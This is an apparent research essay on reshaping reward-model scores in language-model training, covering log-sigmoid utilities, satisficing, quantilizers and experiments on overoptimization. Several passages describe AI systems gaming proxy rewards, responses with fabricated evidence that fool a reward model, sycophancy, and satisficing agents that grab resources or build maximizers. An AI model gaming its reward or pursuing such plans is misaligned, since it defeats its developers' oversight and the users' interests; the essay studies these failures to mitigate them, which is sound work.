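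Fu and colleagues take their reference responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so scores start out close to the reference score, where the sigmoid is steepest. They average the sigmoid over ten references by default, but a single one worked about as well. Results were substantially worse without a reference, and Wang and colleagues likewise found that the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score.

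### Preferred to the reference, but still unacceptable

A percentile compares a response with the base policy's other attempts. With the 85th percentile as the reference, 15% of the base policy's proofs of a theorem count as good even if all of them are wrong, and 85% of its answers to an easy question don't count as good even if all of them are fine. "Good" in the derivation means only "better than the reference", so a developer who wants acceptable answers needs a reference that is barely acceptable.

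Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by changing the question put to annotators, who may reject all the responses they see. The probability that an annotator picks response i is

exp(R_i) / (1 + sum of exp(R_j) over all the responses shown),

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting them all. R_i is therefore the log-odds of picking response i over rejection. Rejection always has a score of zero, so the free constant disappears. For a response shown alone, the chance of acceptance is sigmoid(R), and both transformations apply without a separate reference. The standard can also vary with the prompt, since annotators may reject a slightly inaccurate fact but tolerate a small flaw in a poem.

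This method depends on how the annotation works. The formula treats every response as a separate chance to please the annotator. If one response with R = 0 has a 50% chance of rejection, four near-copies of it have only a 20% chance of all being rejected, although someone who dislikes one copy would presumably dislike them all. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for a fixed prompt but say that similar alternatives would need a richer model. They also warn against rebalancing the data. If annotators reject everything 10% of the time and a developer resamples the data until rejections make up half, every score falls by 2.2, and a response with a 73% chance of acceptance appears to have a 23% chance.

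A score of this kind lets a developer postpone the choice of utility. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, recommends training acceptability scorers with a strictly proper loss, one that is smallest when the model reports the true probability. The developer can then build trade-offs into the rules that use the score. A developer who later wants to treat failures more severely can switch from the sigmoid to the log-sigmoid without retraining the scorer.

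### How many judges agree and how much better a response is

To motivate their transformation, Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. They say a human would find little difference between them if the reference is already good. But under the same Bradley–Terry model, judges comparing them directly would pick the second 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues can still be right if the difference is obvious but unimportant, like the spelling correction in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

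The opposite case is just as possible. Suppose the reference contains an obvious spelling mistake. Draft A only corrects the mistake and beats the reference 99% of the time. Draft B corrects it too but also gives much better advice, and 95% of judges prefer it to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats the reference 99.95% of the time. With beta at 1, the raw score would multiply B's probability relative to A's by 19, but both transformations raise it by only 1%, so they give almost no credit for the better advice.

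*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each pair of responses its own multiplier for how closely judges attend to the difference in value. A 95% preference then fits a value gap of 0.1 with a multiplier of 29 as well as a gap of 10 with a multiplier of 0.29. Any values that put the responses in the right order within each pair can reproduce the same choices. Varying attention can even make the fitted scores reverse a majority preference. Suppose A beats both B and C 57% of the time, while B beats C 82% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts A at 0.76 and B at 0.89 relative to C, so it ranks B above A.

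One reply is that some developers want to please as many people as possible, and for them the share of judges who accept an answer is the right measure. If a million people ask the same question, raising acceptance from 99% to 99.9% prevents 9,000 failures, as many as raising it from 50% to 50.9%. But the share is the right measure only if every failure matters equally, and a reader who misses a joke loses less than one who takes the wrong dose of a medicine.

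The other reply is to choose a more demanding reference. With draft A as the reference, B has a 95% chance of being good and A has 50%, so the log-sigmoid multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 1.9. This largely restores the difference lost with the weaker reference. The argument for flattening is therefore only as strong as the claim that improvements beyond the reference matter little, which has to come from knowledge of the task.

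### Conditioning on goodness as a choice of goal

Wang and colleagues' utility follows from their goal by Bayes' rule, but the preference data don't require that goal. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require that an evaluation of a language model rise with the probability that judges prefer its response, and that it weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that any such evaluation is an average of h(p), where p is the probability of beating a comparison response and h is some increasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting h to the log-odds, the logarithm or p itself gives the raw score, the log-sigmoid or the sigmoid respectively, so all three meet these requirements.

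The choice of h matters because of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, and if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy always gives the top-scoring response, whatever h is. When there is a penalty, h determines which improvements justify the added divergence. Zhang and Ranganath trained models with each of the three choices of h, and none was consistently best.

A better argument for the logarithm applies when a response has to meet several standards at once. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the chance of passing both is the product of the two chances, and its logarithm is the sum of the two log-sigmoids. Wang and colleagues compare a response with a 90% chance on each standard to one with chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would not favour either. The sum of log-sigmoids favours the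 first, which has an 81% chance of passing both standards, compared with 45% for the second. This argument does not depend on whether the reward model is accurate at high scores, but it holds only if the developer needs both properties and would not trade one for the other.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The reward model's estimate of the chance that a response is good can be overconfident. Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference with the win rate according to another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a predicted chance of about 80%. The log-sigmoid reduces the effect of such overconfidence but doesn't remove it. If the true win rate stopped rising there, the log-sigmoid would still favour a response with a predicted chance of 99% over one with 80% by a factor of 1.24,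 compared with a factor of 25 for the raw score.

Overconfidence can also make a curve flatten too early. Suppose the scores are in the right order but all the gaps between them are twice as large as they should be. A response that scores 4.6 points above the reference then has a 91% chance of being good, not 99%, and at that score its chance rises about four times as fast as the uncorrected sigmoid implies.

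A developer can correct an error of scale with a few labels. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which replaces the score gap d with a × d + b before applying the sigmoid and fits a and b to labelled comparisons. When it fitted them on half of a benchmark, the predicted confidence on the other half differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. Errors may still be larger among the highest scores, and a straight-line correction cannot reproduce a win rate that stops rising at 80%.

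Small changes in a probability near 0 or 1 can also greatly change other probabilities calculated from it. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options, where i beats k about 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. If one trained model puts the first probability at 98.01% and another puts it at 99.99%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives i a 50% chance of beating j with the first model and a 99.5% chance with the second. (The paper gives the second figure as 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.) A very weak reference can cause the same problem. If judges almost always prefer the model's responses to it, small errors in those probabilities correspond to large errors in the score gaps. A reference of similar quality to the responses keeps most probabilities far enough from 0 and 1 that a modest number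 of comparisons can check them.

A reward model's calibration also depends on which language model wrote the responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. Before calibration, these models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when the language model writing the solution was weaker or the problems were harder. Calibrating them brought the average error close to zero across models and datasets.

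## Aiming for good enough, and diminishing returns in the goal itself

The remaining argument for a concave utility is that many tasks only need a good enough answer. Someone who asks for a shop's opening hours gains nothing from a superb answer if they already have a correct one.

### Simon's acceptable price

Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations economists attributed to them, such as putting a definite value on every possible outcome. He suggested that people class outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, depending on whether they reach an "aspiration level", and take the first satisfactory option they find. A year later he called this "satisficing".

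Simon gives the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One might object that the seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One of Simon's replies is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another is that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may approximate a utility function with sharply diminishing returns.

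Only the reply about diminishing returns supports a concave utility. In an appendix, Simon shows that a seller who wants the highest average sale price should accept any offer above the average price they can expect by waiting. Suppose each day's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take the last day's offer if they reach it. They should then accept any offer above $15,000 on the second-to-last day and above $16,250 the day before that. This seller values every dollar equally and stops only because the search is limited. Similarly, a developer who stops generating drafts to save computing time may still value every point of quality equally.

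### Four rules for good enough

A reward model can be used with a standard c in several ways. A cap, min(u, c), counts every point up to c and none beyond it. A pass mark gives 1 to scores of at least c and 0 to lower scores. Threshold sampling draws only from the base policy's responses that score at least c, and keeps their relative probabilities the same. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, ranks responses by score and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution.

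Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. The reward model scores A, B and C at their true quality, but it overrates D because of D's fabricated evidence. The table uses a beta of 1 for the raw score, the cap and the pass mark.

| Response | Score | True quality | Base policy | Raw score | Cap at 2 | Pass mark at 2 | Threshold at 2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
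| A | 0 | 0 | 50% | 8.9% | 17.9% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 30% | 14.5% | 29.2% | 22.3% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 18% | 23.7% | 47.6% | 36.4% | 90% | 45% |
| D | 5 | -3 | 2% | 52.9% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 10% | 5% |
| Average quality | | | 0.60 | -0.97 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

All four rules keep D at one ninth of C's probability, as in the base policy, while training on the raw score makes D more than twice as likely as C. The bottom row can't be used to rank the rules, because they move the policy different distances from the base policy. With beta near zero, the cap and the pass mark give the same result as threshold sampling.

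Below the standard, the cap still makes B more likely relative to A, while the pass mark treats both as failures. A pass mark is not concave, so it can favour gambling. Under a pass mark of 2, a policy that always scores 1.9 gets a reward of 0, while one that scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.1. Under the cap, they average 1.9 and 0.2. Simon's approximation is therefore good above the aspiration level, where a sharply flattening utility is nearly flat, but poor below it, where that utility is steepest.

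In this example, threshold sampling at 2 is the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.2, because C and D make up 20% of base responses. The two rules differ when prompts vary in difficulty. If one response in 10,000 reaches the standard, threshold sampling multiplies its probability by 10,000, while the quantilizer multiplies it by 5 and mostly returns responses below the standard. If 90% of responses reach the standard, threshold sampling changes little, while the quantilizer discards many good answers.

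### The quantilizer's limit on cost

A q-quantilizer never multiplies a response's probability by more than 1/q, so if a cost is never negative, its average under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times its average under the base policy. In the example, D's score overstates its quality by 8, so the average overstatement is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 under the base policy and 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 under the quantilizer. This is an increase by the maximum factor, 1/0.4 = 2.5, because all of the overstatement comes from D, which is in the top fraction.

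The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a researcher, summarised her work in *New paper* (2015), which adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. Taylor explains why in a later post, *Another view of quantilizers* (2016). Suppose a developer knows only that the proxy is fairly accurate on average over the base distribution. In the worst case, all the error falls on the responses whose probability has grown most, so the safest approach is to limit that growth for every response and pick the highest scores within the limit. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer both make a response at most 10 times as likely, but the quantilizer's picks outrank 95% of base responses on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10.

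The quantilizer's guarantee depends on whether the proxy overrates or underrates responses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers a proxy that may overrate responses but never underrates them. If it overrates them by at most k on average under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average true quality is at least its average score minus k/q. If the proxy can underrate responses without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either maximizing the score or copying the base distribution has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

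The limit is also a worst case, and the actual error can be far below it. When quality and error are both standard normal, overrating averages 0.40 under the base policy, so a 0.1-quantilizer's average error cannot exceed 4.0, but it is actually 1.24.

The limit becomes much weaker when a quantilizer makes choices in sequence. Sampling each of 100 tokens from its top half can multiply a text's probability by 2^100, or about 10^30, so a developer would need to quantilize whole responses instead of single tokens. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do poorly.

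Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real goal was to stay up and move forward. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But quantilizing clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Only 380 games were recorded, so even the top tenth contained just 38, and a shortage of data may partly explain the result.

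A pass mark might also reduce the incentive to game a proxy. A commenter on Carey's post *When to use quantilization* imagines teachers whose pay depends on test scores. With only a pass mark, bad teachers will still teach to the test, but good teachers who care about real learning can pass without doing so. Carey replied that nothing in the argument limits how far teachers might exploit the metric.

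### Why the threshold should be moderate

Aiming for good enough protects against error only if the standard is moderate. The theorem on heavy-tailed error models selection as threshold sampling, so a very high threshold fails in the same way as maximizing. In the earlier example with 5% gross errors, the best threshold accepted about the top 10% of responses.

Discarding the very highest scores can help further. In the same example, accepting only scores between 2 and 5, instead of all scores above 2, raises average quality from 1.05 to 1.23. The forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* includes the more general point that removing the top can be optimal when the proxy gets worse quickly enough outside the region where it is known to be accurate. To do this, the developer has to know roughly where the proxy starts to get worse.

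A moderate threshold may rise over time. Simon expected people to raise their aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find. If a developer keeps doing the same as a model improves, the result approaches maximization. Repeated quantilizing also approaches maximization. After five rounds with q = 0.1, each starting from the previous round's output, the model samples from the top 0.001% of the original distribution.

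*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. This fairly describes the worst case, but gains and dangers need not grow together. In the gross-error example, most of the harm comes from raising the threshold beyond its best level.

### Maximizing the chance of reaching the bound

The main objection to bounded utility is that an agent with a bounded utility function is still a maximizer. Once it has probably reached the bound, it can still raise its expected utility by becoming more certain that it has. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If using all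 reachable matter to paint cars makes success even slightly more likely, that plan has the highest expected utility.

One reply is to set a standard for expected utility instead, so that any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable. This standard permits both modest plans and the extreme one. MIRI describes a related worry that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to satisfice.

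A second reply is to aim for an exact target. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal a given number. Exceeding the target then has no advantage, but individual outcomes can still be extreme. For example, a policy that scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise has the same average as one that always scores 2.

A quantilizer avoids the problem as long as extreme plans are rare in its base distribution. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution would hand control to a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer takes such an action at most once in 100,000 decisions.

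For language models, the KL penalty provides a similar answer. If utility is the chance of success and beta is 0.1, raising that chance from 99.9% to 99.99% makes a response only 1.009 times as likely relative to other responses. No response can become more than about 22,000 times (exp(1/0.1)) as likely as it was under the base policy. With beta at 0.01, the limit is about 10^43, which is too high to offer any protection. The objection therefore has little force when utility is bounded and the penalty is substantial, but it applies fully when there is no penalty.

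### Linear and diminishing returns

Armstrong later gave a different reason for stopping at good enough. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability that its goal is to spend time on the left and 49.9% that its goal is to spend time on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which looks like an absurd response to such a small difference.

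Armstrong argues that the policy is nevertheless reasonable. Returns are linear and the goals exclude each other, so moving back and forth only wastes turns. Even someone who cared only about the right square would accept the policy before learning which goal was more probable, if each goal had an equal chance of being that one. He thinks people fear such outcomes because they believe the things they value have diminishing returns, so that twice as much friendship would not make up for having no fun.

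To see the difference, suppose a model has 100 words for an answer and can spend them on explanation or on examples. There is a 60% chance that the reader values only explanation and a 40% chance that the reader values only examples. With linear returns, x words of explanation have an expected value of

0.6 × x + 0.4 × (100 - x),

which is highest when x is 100. With square-root returns, the expected value is

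0.6 × √x + 0.4 × √(100 - x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x/(100 - x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so x is about 69.

| Words of explanation | Expected value, linear | Expected value, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0 | 6.00 |
| 69 | 53.8 | 7.21 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 7.07 |

If the probabilities were 50.1% and 49.9%, the linear solution would still use all 100 words for explanation, while the square-root solution would use 50.2.

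The square root has to apply to each goal separately. Taking the square root of the linear total, √(0.6 × x + 0.4 × (100 - x)), leaves the best choice at 100 words, because an increasing function doesn't change which total is largest. Armstrong's argument therefore supports flattening each quality's score before adding the scores together, as the sum of log-sigmoids for helpfulness and harmlessness did. It gives much less support to flattening a single overall score.

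Armstrong also requires the candidates to include the true goal, without lowering its probability for being complicated. He considers this the hardest condition to ensure. The candidates must share a common scale, too. A commenter worried that goals with slowly diminishing returns would dominate an average over the candidates, and Armstrong replied that rescaling the goals would prevent this.

### When the proxy leaves something out

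A reward model may not measure one of the goals at all. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, analyses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of this problem. In the model, the state of the world has several features, each of which takes resources to increase, and the proxy depends on only some of them. If the proxy always rises with the features it includes, maximizing it drives all the others to their lowest possible values, because any resources spent on them could raise the proxy instead.

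In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below 0, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Starting from 3 and 3, maximizing the proxy raises x to 4.25 and lowers y to 0, so true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 and 2, the same process raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Maximizing the proxy is harmful only if the starting point already had enough of the feature that the proxy leaves out.

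Bounding true utility doesn't remove the problem. If true utility is sigmoid(x + y), which never exceeds 1, maximizing the proxy from x = 3 and y = 3 still lowers it, though only from 0.998 to 0.986. With sigmoid(x + y - 5), it falls from 0.73 to 0.32. A bound makes the loss small only when both outcomes are close to the ceiling. Neth proves a more general result. Suppose the world now has some of a feature that the proxy omits, and every outcome with the minimum of that feature would be worse than the present. Neth calls this condition Actual Balance and proves that, when it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse. The condition still holds after any strictly increasing transformation of true utility, including a concave one.

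Flattening the proxy helps only in some cases. A smooth curve such as 1 - exp(-x) keeps rising, so without a penalty its maximum is still at x = 4.25 and y = 0. A cap at 3.5 allows x to rise to 3.5 while y stays at 3, for a total of 6.5, but an outcome with y at 0 can get the same capped score. A penalty for moving away from the starting point would favour keeping y at 3. Reaching a cap of 4 forces y down to 2 or less, which cancels the whole gain, so the cap has to be moderate even though the proxy measures x without error.

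Neth considers two ways to avoid such failures. The first is to change the proxy during optimization so that it tracks the features that matter most and least at each point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a version of this reaches the best outcome, but it requires measuring how much each feature matters, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary. The second, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when true utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and repeat. This requires knowing only whether outcomes are getting better or worse, but that can be hard to tell if the harm appears late, as it did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

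## What flattening changes in training, and what experiments found

All four arguments support the same change to training, which is to replace the raw score u with a flatter function f(u). The formula for KL-penalized training shows how this affects each response's probability, but whether it produces better models has to be tested by experiment.

### A KL penalty that grows with the score

Take two responses to the same prompt, with scores u and u + δ. Training multiplies the odds of the second against the first by exp((f(u + δ) - f(u))/beta). For a small δ, the difference in utility is about f'(u) × δ, where f'(u) is the slope of f at u, so the factor is roughly

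exp(δ / (beta/f'(u))).

Training on the raw score with a KL coefficient of beta/f'(u) would give the same factor, so a concave utility acts like a KL penalty whose coefficient rises with the score. The log-sigmoid utility follows from the goal of sampling good responses. Its slope at d points above the reference is 1/(1 + exp(d)), so the local KL coefficient is beta × (1 + exp(d)). The table gives this coefficient as a multiple of beta.

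| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 1 | 1.05 | 22 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 22 |

A cap leaves the coefficient at beta below the cap and makes it infinite above.

Raising beta, the KL coefficient, would weaken training by the same proportion at every score, while the log-sigmoid weakens it mainly at high scores. But the log-sigmoid is never steeper than the raw score, so it also weakens training overall, and a developer has to lower beta to move the policy as far as before. Wang and colleagues did so in their experiments on helpfulness, where they tried betas from 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw score and from 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid. Comparing two utilities at the same beta therefore mixes the effect of their shapes with the effect of training strength. In extreme cases the flatter utility gives almost no training signal,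 as happened with sigmoid rewards in *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on video generation.

### More effort on prompts with poor answers

Suppose a hard prompt has two equally likely responses that score -3 and -2 relative to the reference, and an easy prompt has two that score 2 and 3. The better response scores one point higher on both prompts. The table shows its probability after training, with beta chosen so that the total divergence is 0.22 nats for each utility.

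| Prompt | Base policy | Raw score (beta = 1) | Log-sigmoid (beta = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| Easy | 50% | 73% | 53% |

Training on the raw score divides the divergence equally between the two prompts, while training on the log-sigmoid puts nearly all of it on the hard prompt. That is an improvement if the answers to the easy prompt are already good enough, which depends on whether the reference is a sensible standard for both prompts.

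Some training methods undo most of this shift. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* points out that this normalization cancels any change that only rescales the rewards or adds a constant, but not a change in curvature.

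For example, suppose three responses to one prompt score 0, 2 and 4 relative to the reference, and three responses to an easier prompt score 4, 6 and 8. After the log-sigmoid, the rewards span 0.67 points on the first prompt and only 0.018 on the second. GRPO then rescales both groups to the same standard deviation. The standardized rewards are -1.40, 0.52 and 0.88 on the first prompt, and -1.41, 0.57 and 0.84 on the second. With raw scores, they would be -1.22, 0 and 1.22 on both. The log-sigmoid still narrows the gap between the two best responses, but it no longer shifts training effort from the easier prompt to the harder one.

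### A surplus no longer pays for a failure

When a developer adds raw scores, a surplus on one can make up for a failure on another, as in the earlier example of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes how training on a sum can keep favouring an objective that has little room left to improve.

Flattening the scores before adding them changes how much a gain in one counts relative to a gain in another. If a response is 3 points above the reference on helpfulness and 3 points below it on harmlessness, the slope of the log-sigmoid is 0.047 for helpfulness and 0.953 for harmlessness. A small gain in harmlessness then adds about 20 times as much to the total as an equal gain in helpfulness.

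Flattening scores before adding them can also change which draft best-of-n picks, although flattening a single score does not. Suppose one draft scores 3 and -1 relative to the two references, and another scores 1 and 0.5. The first wins on the raw sum, 2 to 1.5, but the second wins on the sum of log-sigmoids, -0.79 to -1.36.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, use a related method. They standardize each of M scores within a group of responses, as GRPO does with a single reward, and combine the standardized scores Z_j with a soft minimum:

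-(1/k) × log(average of exp(-k × Z_j)).

This is the ordinary average when k is near zero and the lowest score when k is very large. With k equal to 1, a response with standardized scores of 2 and -2 gets -1.33, while one that scores 0 on both gets 0, although both average 0.

They tested this on medical questions with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, training each model five times. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rubrics, the 14-billion-parameter models trained with the soft minimum finished with an average score of 0.217, against 0.042 for those trained with the plain average. The gap was much smaller at their best checkpoints, 0.254 against 0.207. For the 7-billion-parameter models, training with a single overall grade from the judge worked about as well as the soft minimum, with final scores of 0.160 for the single grade and 0.152 for the soft minimum.

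The soft minimum also has a drawback when one of the scores is unreliable, because it gives more weight to low scores whether the response is poor or the score is wrong. When Montero and colleagues corrupted one criterion with random labels, that criterion received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under a strict minimum.

### Flattening each score and flattening the average

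A utility only protects against extreme scores if the developer applies it to each response's score before averaging. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of producing a response that scores 1,000, and its other responses score 0. The average score is 10. Capping each score at 5 lowers the average to 0.05.

Capping the average instead gives no such protection, because a policy can reach an average of 5 with a 0.5% chance of scoring 1,000. It then gets the same result as a policy whose responses all score 5. A developer who trains on the raw score and stops once the average reaches a target is in effect capping the average.

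The problem gets worse with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective equal to a bounded function of the average score, such as its sigmoid, minus the KL penalty. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could raise its average score by 10 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Starting from an average of 0, this brings the sigmoid to 0.99995. A policy that improved its ordinary answers could gain at most another 0.00005 and would incur a larger KL penalty. Near-optimal policies therefore leave true quality close to the base policy's level. Bounding each response's score prevents this, because responses that occur 0.001% of the time can then contribute at most 0.001% of the bound to the average. Kwa and colleagues note that research on Atari games has long used such a limit, clipping each change in game score to between -1 and 1.

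A concave function of an average score can be useful even when no single score is extreme. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, analyses concave functions of the success rate on each problem, which move effort towards harder problems. With a square root, for example, a small improvement counts nine times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 81%. Applying the function to individual scores would not have this effect, because each answer is either right or wrong, and any increasing function only changes the two possible values.

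### Log-sigmoid against raw scores

The best evidence for the log-sigmoid comes from Wang and colleagues, because they compared models at similar KL divergences. Their models are small by current standards. They trained two 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Against each reward model, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for 20,000 steps, with several KL coefficients.

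Two judges compared the trained models with the starting model. One was a much larger reward model, under which a response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses on helpfulness, or the 95th on harmlessness. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which chose between a response from the trained model and a random one from the starting model. Models trained on the log-sigmoid won more often at every level of divergence under both judges. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors, but the PaLM 2 judge's agreement makes this less of a concern.

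At similar divergence, training on the log-sigmoid also produced fewer very high and very low scores than training on the raw score, as the mechanism predicts.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often helpful answers were formatted as lists and how often answers told users to consult a professional, two habits that their reward models favoured. They detected the second by searching for seven words, including "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". It had become the dominant theme in the harmlessness model's answers at a divergence of about 14 nats. Both habits became common with the raw score and were much rarer with the log-sigmoid. A list or a referral can be the right answer, so the counts measure a change in style better than a change in quality.

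Wang and colleagues also sorted responses into 20 bins by the smaller reward model's score and plotted the larger reward model's scores within each bin. Overoptimization was milder after training on the log-sigmoid than on the raw score, most clearly among high-scoring responses. If training only reweighted responses by score, and all prompts were alike, quality within each bin would be the same for both utilities. The difference suggests that training on the raw score led the model towards worse kinds of high-scoring response. It could also arise because the bins pool different prompts, and the two utilities favour different prompts.

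On the helpfulness task, they then removed each part of the transformation in turn. Subtracting a reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula predicts for a linear utility. The log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw score. Since the log-sigmoid is concave with or without a reference, concavity alone did not produce the benefit, and the flattening also had to begin at a suitable score for each prompt.

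For helpfulness and harmlessness together, the baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win only if the larger reward models scored it above the starting model's median on both. The sum of log-sigmoids won more often than the baseline, both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-n with up to 191 draws. Best-of-n involves no training, and flattening a single score does not change which response ranks first, so the improvement there must come from how the two scores combine. The gap between the methods grew at high divergence, where overoptimization was worse.

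### A logarithm above a threshold

Economists often assume that the first loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone with none, and that each further loaf is worth less, until another adds almost nothing. The Inada conditions state this formally. The slope of utility has to be infinite at zero and approach zero as the quantity grows. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapt the idea to a reward score r with a threshold t:

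f(r) = log(r - t + 1) above the threshold

f(r) = b × (r - t) at or below it.

This version, with b equal to 2, performed best. The slope is 2 below the threshold and 1 just above it, and then declines slowly. Because the slope below the threshold is finite, the function meets the conditions only loosely. Three points above the threshold, the local KL coefficient is 4 × beta, compared with 21 × beta for a log-sigmoid at the same distance above its reference.

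Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, transforming only the harmlessness score. They trained the baseline on the raw sum. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model judged the responses, according to a 2026 workshop version of the paper. It preferred the model trained with the transformed score in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties, and in 52% of the helpfulness comparisons.

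They also tested each half of the function separately. The win rates in the table leave out ties. The share of all comparisons that ended in a tie is in brackets.

| Below the threshold | Above the threshold | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 | Logarithm | 75% (55%) | 52% (19%) |
| Slope 1 | Logarithm | 88% (82%) | 7% (45%) |
| Slope 2 | Straight line | 65% (52%) | 60% (16%) |

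Flattening only the top failed because the model began to deflect questions. Steepening only the bottom worked about as well as the full function. That version is also concave, since its slope falls from 2 to 1 at the threshold, but every point above the threshold still counts equally. The results therefore support heavier penalties for bad answers more strongly than smaller rewards for good ones.

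The failure is also hard to explain. Flattening the harmlessness score makes gains in harmlessness count for less, which should have pushed the model towards helpfulness, not away from it. Perhaps training outcomes varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to the utility.

The appendix to the 2025 version supports this suspicion. One setting in its search, with slope 1 on both sides of a threshold at -3, adds 3 to every helpfulness score. Adding a constant should not change which policy is best, yet the resulting model beat the baseline in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, the same figures as the main result. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score gave 66% and 51%. The constant may have disturbed the early stages of training, or the runs may have differed by chance. Neither explanation involves curvature, so the 75% win rate is weak evidence that a concave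 utility helps.

### Sigmoid, linear and clipped rewards on one model

Fu and colleagues compared more transformations than anyone else discussed here. They trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, using a reward model that agreed with about 70% of held-out human preferences. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. PPO makes a token more likely when it leads to more reward than the critic predicted.

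DeepSeek-V3 judged the final models against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The first column of results gives the win rate, adjusted for response length. The second gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Training reward | Shape | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 50.0% | 4.56 |
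| Sigmoid of score minus reference | Bends up, then flattens | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Min-max rescaling | Straight | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | Concave | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score | Straight | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Division by running standard deviation | Straight | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipping around running mean | Flat at both ends | 0.0% | 1.26 |

Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far from each score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores seen so far. Clipping limits each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean.

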